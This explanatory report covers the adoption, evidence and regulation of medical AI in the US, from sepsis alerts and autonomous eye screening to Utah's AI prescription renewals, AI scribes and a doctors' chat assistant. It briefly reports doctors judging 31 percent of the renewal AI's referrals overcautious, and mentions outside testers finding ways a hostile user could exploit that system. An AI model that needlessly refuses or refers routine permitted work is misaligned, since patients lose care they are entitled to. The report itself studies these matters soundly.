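Hospitals have been slow to replace the old version. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston departments, switched on version 1 in December 2022, 18 months after the Michigan paper, when Epic had already released version 2. In half of the sepsis cases the alert caught there, it appeared only after the sepsis had begun. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. By August 2025, nearly three years after the better model came out, 95 organisations representing 731 hospitals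 were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. One likely reason is that a hospital has to prepare data and train version 2, whereas version 1 keeps running without any further work.

### Delivery without the evidence step

Installed software let a finished product reach hospitals without delay, and in this case without the testing that would normally have come first. A drug goes through a large trial before it is sold, but the first outside test of the sepsis model in a journal came about three years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Keyhole gallbladder surgery also spread before its trials, but each surgeon had to learn the operation and buy the instruments, whereas a hospital could apply the sepsis model to every adult patient with one decision.

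The missing accuracy check need not have taken long. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on five months of past records and then ran it silently for less than six months. A silent test recruits nobody and exposes no patient to a false alarm, and it would have revealed most of what the Michigan researchers found. Finding out whether patients do better requires a trial like the one at MetroHealth. For AI that arrives through existing software, a forecaster might therefore allow about a year for a careful hospital to check accuracy, and no delay if a hospital skips the check.

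Installation is also a poor measure of use, and counting hospitals would have made the alert look like a fast success. Version 1 scored nearly every adult patient in the hospitals that switched it on, but according to STAT, it sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

### How many hospitals test their models

The newest national figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71 percent of general hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66 percent in 2023. This includes anything from warnings about a patient's decline to predictions of missed appointments. About half of the invited hospitals answered the survey, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse.

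Among hospitals using the leading records vendor, 90 percent had predictive AI, against 50 percent of those using any other vendor. The share was 86 percent for hospitals in a larger system and 37 percent for independent hospitals. Some of the vendor gap must exist because big, wealthy systems tend to choose the leading vendor. But 80 percent of the hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their records vendor, so the installed software was a major way hospitals acquired it. Generative AI, including the scribes that draft clinical notes, is arriving the same way. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals had some generative AI in their records systems in 2024.

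Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82 percent said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, 74 percent had checked for bias, and 79 percent had monitored models after installing them. Only 71 percent had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63 percent a year earlier, and 58 percent monitored all or most of them after installation. Multiplying the 71 percent by the share of hospitals with predictive AI suggests that about half of all American hospitals both use such models and check most of them for accuracy. Fifteen percent of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had checked. The survey relies on hospitals' own descriptions, and a check could mean anything from a six-month silent run to a short review.

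Testing is also weaker where use is growing fastest. The share of these hospitals using predictive AI to simplify billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. Testing billing models less may be a sensible way to use scarce staff, since a billing error is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis. It is harder to justify for a model that picks which outpatients get a follow-up call, because no one may ever notice a patient it wrongly leaves out.

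## AI that makes clinical decisions: eye screening and prescription renewal

The sepsis alert left decisions to nurses and doctors, who could ignore it, whereas the output of autonomous AI takes effect without a professional reviewing each case. American companies have tried autonomous AI for diabetic eye screening and prescription renewal. The FDA authorised the eye test in 2018 after a trial. Utah has let one company attempt prescription renewals since late 2025, on much thinner evidence.

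### Which software needs authorisation

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds, including billing programs, most electronic health records, fitness apps and some software that advises doctors. Advisory software is excluded only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as the patient's record and published guidelines. It must advise a health professional, and that professional must be able to check the reasons for the advice instead of relying mainly on the program.

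A program that suggests a drug to a doctor and shows the guideline behind the suggestion may therefore need no authorisation. A chatbot that gives the same advice to a patient doesn't qualify for the exclusion, and neither does an autonomous system, since nobody checks its reasons. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the conditions strictly and counted programs that warn of sepsis as devices. It relaxed this interpretation in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against advisory software merely for giving doctors a single recommendation, if only one was clinically appropriate.

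Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route, and later competitors can use it as their comparison. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Since the end of 2024, companies have had FDA guidance on getting planned updates approved in advance, which removes part of the delay for products that change after sale.

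The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, the maker of software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a government to inspect devices. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

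These rules cover products, but each US state decides who may practise medicine, so an AI system that does a doctor's job can need permission from both the federal government and a state.

### The first autonomous test

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. Many miss the yearly eye examination that Balas and Boren studied, because it requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist.

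The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded the company IDx in 2010 to put the test in primary care. With its system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), a clinic staff member with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the images are good enough, then looks for signs such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these into one result within minutes, without a doctor interpreting the photographs. If the software detects more than mild disease, the patient should see a specialist. Otherwise, the patient should have another test in 12 months.

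Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Each patient had the AI test. Certified photographers also took a much more thorough set of images, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the AI's result. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both, 198 had more than mild disease. The AI detected 173 of them, missed 25, and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621 patients.

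Adjusted for how the researchers recruited patients, sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) was 87.2 percent and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) was 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the targets set before the trial, which were 85 and 82.5 percent. The trial deliberately included many people with poorly controlled diabetes, which made disease more common than in an average clinic. If one patient in ten had the disease, about half of all referrals would be false alarms at the same accuracy. This is tolerable for a screening test because a false alarm leads to an examination the patient should have had anyway.

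The researchers measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether fewer went blind, because earlier trials had already shown that treatment saves sight. An AI that recommended a new treatment would lack such evidence, so its trial would need to last as long as a drug's.

| Step for IDx-DR | Date |
|---|---|
| Company founded | 2010 |
| Pivotal trial | 2017 |
| Application to the FDA | January 2018 |
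| Authorisation | April 2018 |
| Billing code takes effect | January 2021 |
| Medicare sets a national price | January 2022 |

### Payment, liability and use

The FDA reviewed the eye-screening system in three months, but a national Medicare payment rate took nearly four years. American doctors bill with numbered codes, and until 2021 none described a test that a machine interpreted. That year, code 92229 began to cover retinal imaging with autonomous analysis at the point of care. Medicare left the price to regional contractors in the first year, then paid a national rate of about $45 from 2022. A clinic that tested 300 patients a year at that rate would receive about $13,500. That would have to cover the camera, staff time and the software company's fee, so few clinics would buy the system for the income.

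Liability was less of an obstacle because the company accepted it. IDx, renamed Digital Diagnostics in 2020, carries malpractice insurance for errors in the AI's diagnosis, while the clinic remains responsible for using the system properly and acting on the result. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the same principle in 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage the risk. Accepting liability is easier for a test with one narrow output than for a general adviser, because an insurer can estimate the cost of missing 13 percent of cases of one disease.

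Patients take the test when a clinic offers it. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf et al., 2024), researchers randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either the AI test during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. The participants were younger than the patients for whom the FDA had authorised the test, but adults referred to a specialist face the same obstacle of a second appointment.

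National use has been tiny. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found about 15,000 for code 92229. Of the nearly 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes, perhaps 20 million are adults without known eye disease, the group the test is meant for. The claims therefore amount to less than 0.1 percent of eligible patients over the code's first two and a half years. The database doesn't hold every American claim, but even if it held only one in five, the share would be under half a percent. The count also includes two rival systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2020 and 2022.

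The main obstacle for the eye test therefore changed over time. Until April 2018 it was the years of development and testing needed to get permission, and from then until 2022 it was payment. Since then the most likely obstacles have been the camera, the low fee and the work of fitting another test into a short appointment. Clinics can also manage without autonomous AI by sending the photographs to an eye doctor, who reads them remotely. The AI's advantage is that patients get the result before going home, but the Medicare price does little to reward that.

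### A thousand authorised devices

The FDA had listed 1,247 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. It has lately added more than 200 a year, a rate that would put the total above 1,500 by the end of 2026. Nearly all of these devices assist a professional who makes the final decision.

Wu and colleagues could trace only 16 kinds of AI procedure through billing codes, and only two had more than 10,000 claims. One was the eye test. The other, with about 67,000, was software that uses a heart scan to estimate how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, which can spare a patient a more invasive test. Medicare pays roughly $1,000 for that analysis, over 20 times the eye test's $45 fee. HeartFlow, the company that sells the software, reported in 2025 that doctors had used it for more than 400,000 patients since its launch. Price probably explains part of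 the difference in use, because a $45 fee is unlikely to have paid for the same sales effort. The heart software also arrived earlier, and hospitals already owned the scanners.

Claims also understate the use of AI. If a radiologist uses a program that moves urgent scans to the top of the list, the hospital bills for the scan as usual and no AI code appears. This is partly why doctors report using AI far more often than the claims suggest. Most devices on the FDA's list have no billing code, so a hospital has to pay for the software out of savings or income from extra patients. Hospitals might still use these devices widely, but counts of authorisations and claims can't show whether they do.

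### Prescription renewal in Utah

Prescription renewal needs no camera or other new equipment, since the patient answers questions on a phone. The obstacle was the law, which allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 the Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The initial waiver lasts up to 12 months, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

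Doctronic, a company that had offered a free medical chatbot since September 2023, applied for this exemption. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The licensing division agreed not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice, or to pursue the doctors whose names appear on the renewals, as long as Doctronic followed its protocol. Federal law still applied, and patients could still sue. The service went live in December 2025, and the state announced it the next month (Deseret News, 2026).

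A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The software can't start a drug or change a dose. It could renew sacubitril/valsartan, which is on its list of 191 medicines, but it couldn't help the many heart failure patients whose doctors never prescribed the drug.

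The list excludes controlled substances and injections. Utah officials have also said it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is only partly true, because the list includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and spironolactone for heart failure, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients taking either drug.

The main safeguard is that doctors' review is phased out gradually. Utah has since used similar stages for other companies, including Legion Health and Nolla Health. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs under terms that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also published. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

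| Company | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly |

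Utah later tightened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before the company can apply to advance that group. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors will have to check 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious. Of all requests, about 66 percent were renewals that both the AI and the first doctor supported, 6 percent were renewals that the doctor wouldn't yet have approved,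 and 9 percent were referrals that the doctor considered overcautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a higher figure, 97 percent. When the first doctor hesitated, a second reviewed the case, and the 97 percent counts every renewal that either of them approved. The 91 percent is the fairer measure because it doesn't give the AI two chances to be right, and it would fall well short of the 98 percent that Utah requires of Legion Health. However, state officials told the medical board, in the slides of State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If so, doctors themselves might not reach 98 percent.

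The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. A few hundred cases are too few to reveal much about rare harms. After 250 renewals without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

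These results also don't describe autonomous AI, because doctors were checking the renewals. Fierce Healthcare reported that after seven months of operation, Doctronic was still in the first stage and a doctor was approving every renewal.

### Objections from doctors

In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the scheme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused the next day.

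The clinical objection is that a renewal is also a time to reconsider a drug. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told reporters that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The AMA made a similar point. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The company's published evidence was a study of 500 telehealth visits in which its AI and the doctors reached the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

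The state's best reply, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), was that clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By some estimates, over a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, so for them the alternative may be no renewal at all. But the office conceded that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic's software mainly handles drugs for such illness. The office required the company to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but did not make either compulsory for patients.

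In response to some of the criticism, the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the headache medicine butalbital from the scheme. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor at about 90 days. These conditions would make the service safer but require some of the appointments it was meant to avoid.

Doctronic's original terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office called for removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. Utah now requires companies to have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and every prescription bears a licensed doctor's name. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had criticised the contract as unclear about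 who is responsible for an injury. The new terms help, but in the later stages they leave a doctor nominally responsible for decisions the doctor may never see. Digital Diagnostics made responsibility clearer by insuring the AI's diagnosis itself.

### What held renewal back

Doctronic was delayed mainly by the need for permission. Its chatbot had been public for two years before the agreement, and the renewal service started about two months after it. Payment didn't hold the service up, because patients pay the $4 fee themselves. But a doctor's time to check each request probably costs more than $4, so the company needs the state's approval to reach a review stage where the service could make money. The tougher rule for drug groups has delayed that further.

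A simpler legal change that requires no AI testing may reduce the need for the AI renewal service. Since 6 May 2026, Utah prescriptions for non-controlled drugs can include refills for up to two years instead of one, according to NABP's *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter* (2026). A doctor who uses the full period will have to renew prescriptions half as often.

Utah has kept expanding its scheme, and its officials told the medical board that they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. Arizona, Texas and later Wyoming have created similar exemption programmes, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them modelled on a text from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, some other states are instead legislating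 to keep licences for humans.

Federal agencies have neither adopted the Utah model nor stopped it. A research agency in the US health department is funding work on AI agents that would manage heart disease. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. They regard their service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the acne service was a medical device that needed FDA review first. If the FDA decides such software is a device, companies might have to stop and apply for authorisation, even in states that have welcomed them.

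## AI note-taking and medical chat assistants

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note, and medical chat assistants answer a doctor's questions about a patient's care. Both leave decisions to the doctor, unlike Doctronic's renewal software. The two tools have spread within about two years, although the speed depends heavily on how one measures adoption.

### How an AI scribe works

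With the patient's consent, the doctor records the visit on a phone or computer. According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of a roll-out in England, software detects the speech and separates the speakers, and a large language model then turns the transcript into a summary and a structured note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Some AI scribes write straight into the electronic record, while others are separate apps that the doctor has to copy the text from.

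Older dictation software only typed what the doctor dictated. An AI scribe has to interpret a conversation, so it can leave something out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent a detail, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns.

As generally sold, a scribe needs no device authorisation because it is meant to produce a record, not to diagnose or treat. A scribe that also suggested diagnoses would have to meet the conditions for advisory software. This distinction may soon matter because Abridge, one of the largest scribe companies, is adding tools that help doctors make decisions.

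Without a regulator's review, buyers have little evidence of accuracy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found few independent studies in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). Some products keep neither the recording nor the transcript, so a hospital can't compare the note with what the patient said. A sepsis model, by contrast, leaves scores that researchers can check against patients' later records.

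### Hospitals, doctors and visits

The best national count of scribes covers hospitals that use Epic's records software. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used Epic data to identify health systems that had installed, or were installing, at least one of the 12 scribes in Epic's online marketplace in June 2025. They counted every hospital in those systems as an adopter, even if its own doctors did not have the software yet. By this definition, 1,744 of 2,784 Epic hospitals had adopted a scribe. Yang and Graetz had no data on hospitals with other records vendors, so 1,744 is a minimum for the country's 6,561 hospitals.

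After adjustment for other differences, adoption was 70 percent among non-profit hospitals, 45 percent among government hospitals and 29 percent among for-profit ones. Hospitals with healthier finances and heavier workloads also adopted more. The for-profit figure is surprising if scribes pay for themselves, as their vendors claim. But the sample included only about 330 for-profit hospitals, and if a few chains own most of them, a few head-office decisions could explain the low figure.

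Surveys of doctors give both higher and lower figures. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and early February. The association reports that 81 percent use AI professionally, which it calls double the 2023 share of 38 percent. But the 81 percent includes 9 percent who were unsure what their practice offered, an option the 2023 survey did not have. The fairer comparison is between 38 percent and the 72 percent who reported at least one use from a list of 17, which is still nearly double.

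Most of those uses are not AI scribes. The closest category, at 28 percent, combines visit notes, medical charts and billing codes. Some doctors who use an AI scribe may instead have chosen the category that includes progress notes, at 30 percent.

Doctors who have an AI scribe often don't use it. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom got a scribe between 2023 and 2025. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, gave scribes to randomly chosen doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and recorded how many visits they used them for.

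| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who use AI for something, or are unsure what their practice offers | Early 2026 | 81% | American Medical Association |
| Physicians who use AI for at least one listed task | Early 2026 | 72% | American Medical Association |
| Epic hospitals in a system that had installed or was installing a scribe | June 2025 | 63% | Yang and Graetz |
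| Physicians who use AI to summarise research and standards of care | Early 2026 | 39% | American Medical Association |
| Clinicians with a scribe who used it for at least half of their notes | 2023–2025 | 32% | Rotenstein and colleagues |
| Visits in which doctors with a scribe used it | Late 2024 | 30–34% | Lukac and colleagues |
| Physicians who use AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes | Early 2026 | 28% | American Medical Association |
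| All US hospitals, if no hospital outside Epic had a scribe | June 2025 | 27% | Calculated from Yang and Graetz |
| Physicians who use AI to help with diagnosis | Early 2026 | 17% | American Medical Association |

The 32 percent figure is probably too low because vendors supplied no usage data for a quarter of the clinicians. Among those with data, 43 percent used the scribe for at least half of their notes.

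Both the level of physicians' AI use and its apparent growth rate depend on the task. Between the association's 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share of physicians using AI for research summaries rose from 13 to 39 percent, compared with 21 to 28 percent for notes and billing and 12 to 17 percent for diagnosis. Assuming logistic curves that level off at 100 percent, and given that the surveys were one to two years apart, research summaries would have passed 50 percent during 2026. Notes and billing would reach it between mid-2028 and early 2031, and diagnosis between about 2030 and 2034. Two surveys are far too few to make these dates reliable, and the 2026 survey also counted incomplete responses, which the earlier ones left out. Still, a forecaster who measured medical AI by the headline figure would conclude that use had already passed 50 percent, while one interested in diagnosis would expect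 that to take years.

### A four-month roll-out

Hospital policy can greatly affect how much clinicians use AI scribes. At four of the five centres Rotenstein and colleagues studied, eligible clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe. Cleveland Clinic instead aimed to enrol nearly all of its outpatient clinicians. Its roll-out began in March 2025 and enrolled more than 4,000 clinicians within four months (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*).

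The clinic had already tested several products and chosen one. It wrote enrolment targets into the vendor's contract, ran live online training three times a day and gave department heads dashboards showing who had attended. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 took the training and 4,826 (79 percent) used the scribe at least once. A year later, established users were recording 70 percent of their eligible visits. That is more than double the share in the UCLA trial, but the comparison overstates Cleveland's lead. Established users were those who had already used the scribe at least 50 times, which excludes anyone who gave up sooner. Some of the researchers also work for the vendor, Ambience Healthcare.

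Even so, four months is very short for a change in how thousands of doctors write notes. It helped that Cleveland, like the hospitals that switched on the sepsis alert, already had the records software. The four months also exclude the earlier testing of rival products. A hospital starting from nothing would have to do that testing or choose a product without it.

### Evidence after adoption

The first randomised trial of AI scribes appeared in November 2025, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. At least five months earlier, most Epic hospitals already belonged to a health system that had adopted them. If the delay is measured from that trial, following Balas and Boren's method, it is negative for Epic hospitals, as it was for keyhole gallbladder surgery. The delay for individual doctors can't be calculated yet because fewer than 50 percent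 use AI for notes.

Lukac and colleagues ran a trial that assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual methods for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but the comparison group also got 18 seconds faster, perhaps because they knew they were being timed. The difference, adjusted for other factors, was 9.5 percent. Doctors with DAX Copilot, which is among the most widely installed scribes in Epic hospitals, did no better than the comparison group.

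The average includes visits in which doctors left the scribe off. If all the savings came from the 30 percent of visits in which they used Nabla, it would have saved them over a minute per note in those visits. Doctors reported that both products "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found larger benefits. Its 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports a 20 percent fall in burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day spent on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. Professional fulfilment, one of the two main outcomes, did not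 improve significantly (Consultant360, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). The hospital system expanded from 66 licences to more than 600 only after the trial, while few other hospitals seem to have waited for one. Majid Afshar, who led the trial, compared the scribe to a new drug that needs a clinical trial (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*).

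The largest study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, compared clinicians who received an AI scribe with those who did not, using the method Adler-Milstein and Jha used for electronic records. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, about 10 percent less. They spent only 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall, so some of the saved time probably went into other tasks there, such as answering messages. They worked about three fewer minutes outside scheduled hours, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and saw one extra patient every two weeks. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation.

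Most of these clinicians volunteered, and volunteers may have the most to gain from a scribe. The researchers also had good data for only about five months after each clinician started. Either limitation could make the estimate too high or too low for an ordinary clinic. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a newer study that also found a modest time saving, along with longer notes, which other clinicians then have to read.

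Burnout fell most in the studies with the weakest designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. In the UCLA trial, which had a comparison group, burnout scores improved by about 7 percent. Even in that trial, doctors knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the burnout studies and found that the result of a new study would probably fall in a range that includes no effect, so a hospital buying a scribe can't count on less burnout among its own doctors.

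The case for scribes is therefore real but modest, and it hardly explains why they spread so quickly. A likelier reason is that doctors who choose to use a scribe see a finished draft at the end of the first visit. It is much harder for them to notice that a symptom is missing from the draft, particularly if they have no recording to check. Keyhole surgery also had visible benefits and less visible harms.

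### Who gains from the billing

Hospitals also adopted scribes because they may bring in money. American doctors bill visits at different levels depending on complexity or length, and a fuller note can support a higher level. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. Those with a scribe billed 1.81 more units of work a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and insurers did not reject more of their claims than before. Rotenstein and colleagues found a gain of about $2,000 a year. The gains per doctor are small, but they may cover much of the cost of the software.

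Neither study shows whether the extra billing reflected more care, more complete notes or exaggeration. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that use scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the higher levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence that scribes caused the increase, because they became common only near the end of the period, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the analysis had no comparison group. Trilliant had earlier found billing levels rising in physician offices generally, so scribes can't be the whole cause.

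Insurers and hospitals disagree, in line with their own interests, about whether AI-assisted billing raises spending. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports an estimate from a data company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers that it added $2.3 billion over three years. The estimate covers all kinds of hospital billing software, not just scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population. Axios reports that some insurers are already cutting payments or checking billing more closely. If they take back the extra revenue, hospitals will have to justify scribes by the time saved, and slower adopters may decide against them. Vendors, meanwhile, are putting more emphasis on revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, notes that Doximity, an online network for physicians, now offers a free scribe,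 which leaves rivals to compete on how much revenue their scribes bring in for customers.

### Chat assistants that doctors choose themselves

Cleveland Clinic had to choose a product, sign a contract and train its staff before doctors could use a scribe. A doctor can get OpenEvidence, the most popular medical chat assistant in the United States, by entering the identification number the federal government gives licensed providers and downloading the app. The app is free because drug and device companies pay for advertisements that appear while the doctor waits for an answer. The doctor types a question or describes a patient's symptoms, without naming the patient, and the software replies with a summary and links to the medical papers behind it. Those links may help keep the software outside the device rules.

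Hospital managers may not know that their doctors are using these apps. Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned in a 2025 meeting with the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors were regular users. "We treated physicians like consumers," said Daniel Nadler, the company's founder. In March 2026, Mount Sinai announced a link to the app from its patient records, but did not give the company access to patient data.

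When an institution buys a tool, staff are supposed to check its security, accuracy, cost and liability. Each check takes time and can stop the purchase. When doctors choose tools for themselves, they must do all of these checks while busy with patients. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 percent of physicians said that validation by a trusted body was important before they would adopt an AI tool, and 71 percent were concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution had not provided. Their behaviour suggests that these concerns can be outweighed when a product is free and convenient.

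OpenEvidence, which appeared in 2024, has grown quickly, though most of the figures come from the company. In January 2026 the company announced that it had handled 18 million consultations in December, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. By April 2026 the figure was nearly 27 million, from about 650,000 American physicians, or two-thirds of the profession, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which relays an NBC News report.

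The company's January claim that more than 40 percent of physicians used the product on an average day is harder to believe. That same month, the American Medical Association found that only 39 percent used any AI to summarise research or standards of care. Both could be true if many doctors don't think of looking something up on their phone as part of their practice. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service, found that 45 percent used OpenEvidence, but Offcall didn't report how often. Together, the figures suggest that the share of American doctors using OpenEvidence reached half sometime between late 2025 and mid-2026, about two years after launch.

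The best record of use is an October 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA, which the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises. It covers 271 million questions from more than 950,000 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to more than 703,000, doubling about every 12 weeks on average, and 90 percent returned from one month to the next. Not all clinicians are doctors, so these figures don't directly give the share of doctors who are users. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses its articles to the company.

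Adoption looks more modest when measured per patient. The 27 million consultations in April average about 42 per active physician, or two per working day. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would consult the tool about one in ten of them. That may be enough, since most visits raise no question that needs looking up, and nobody knows what full use would be.

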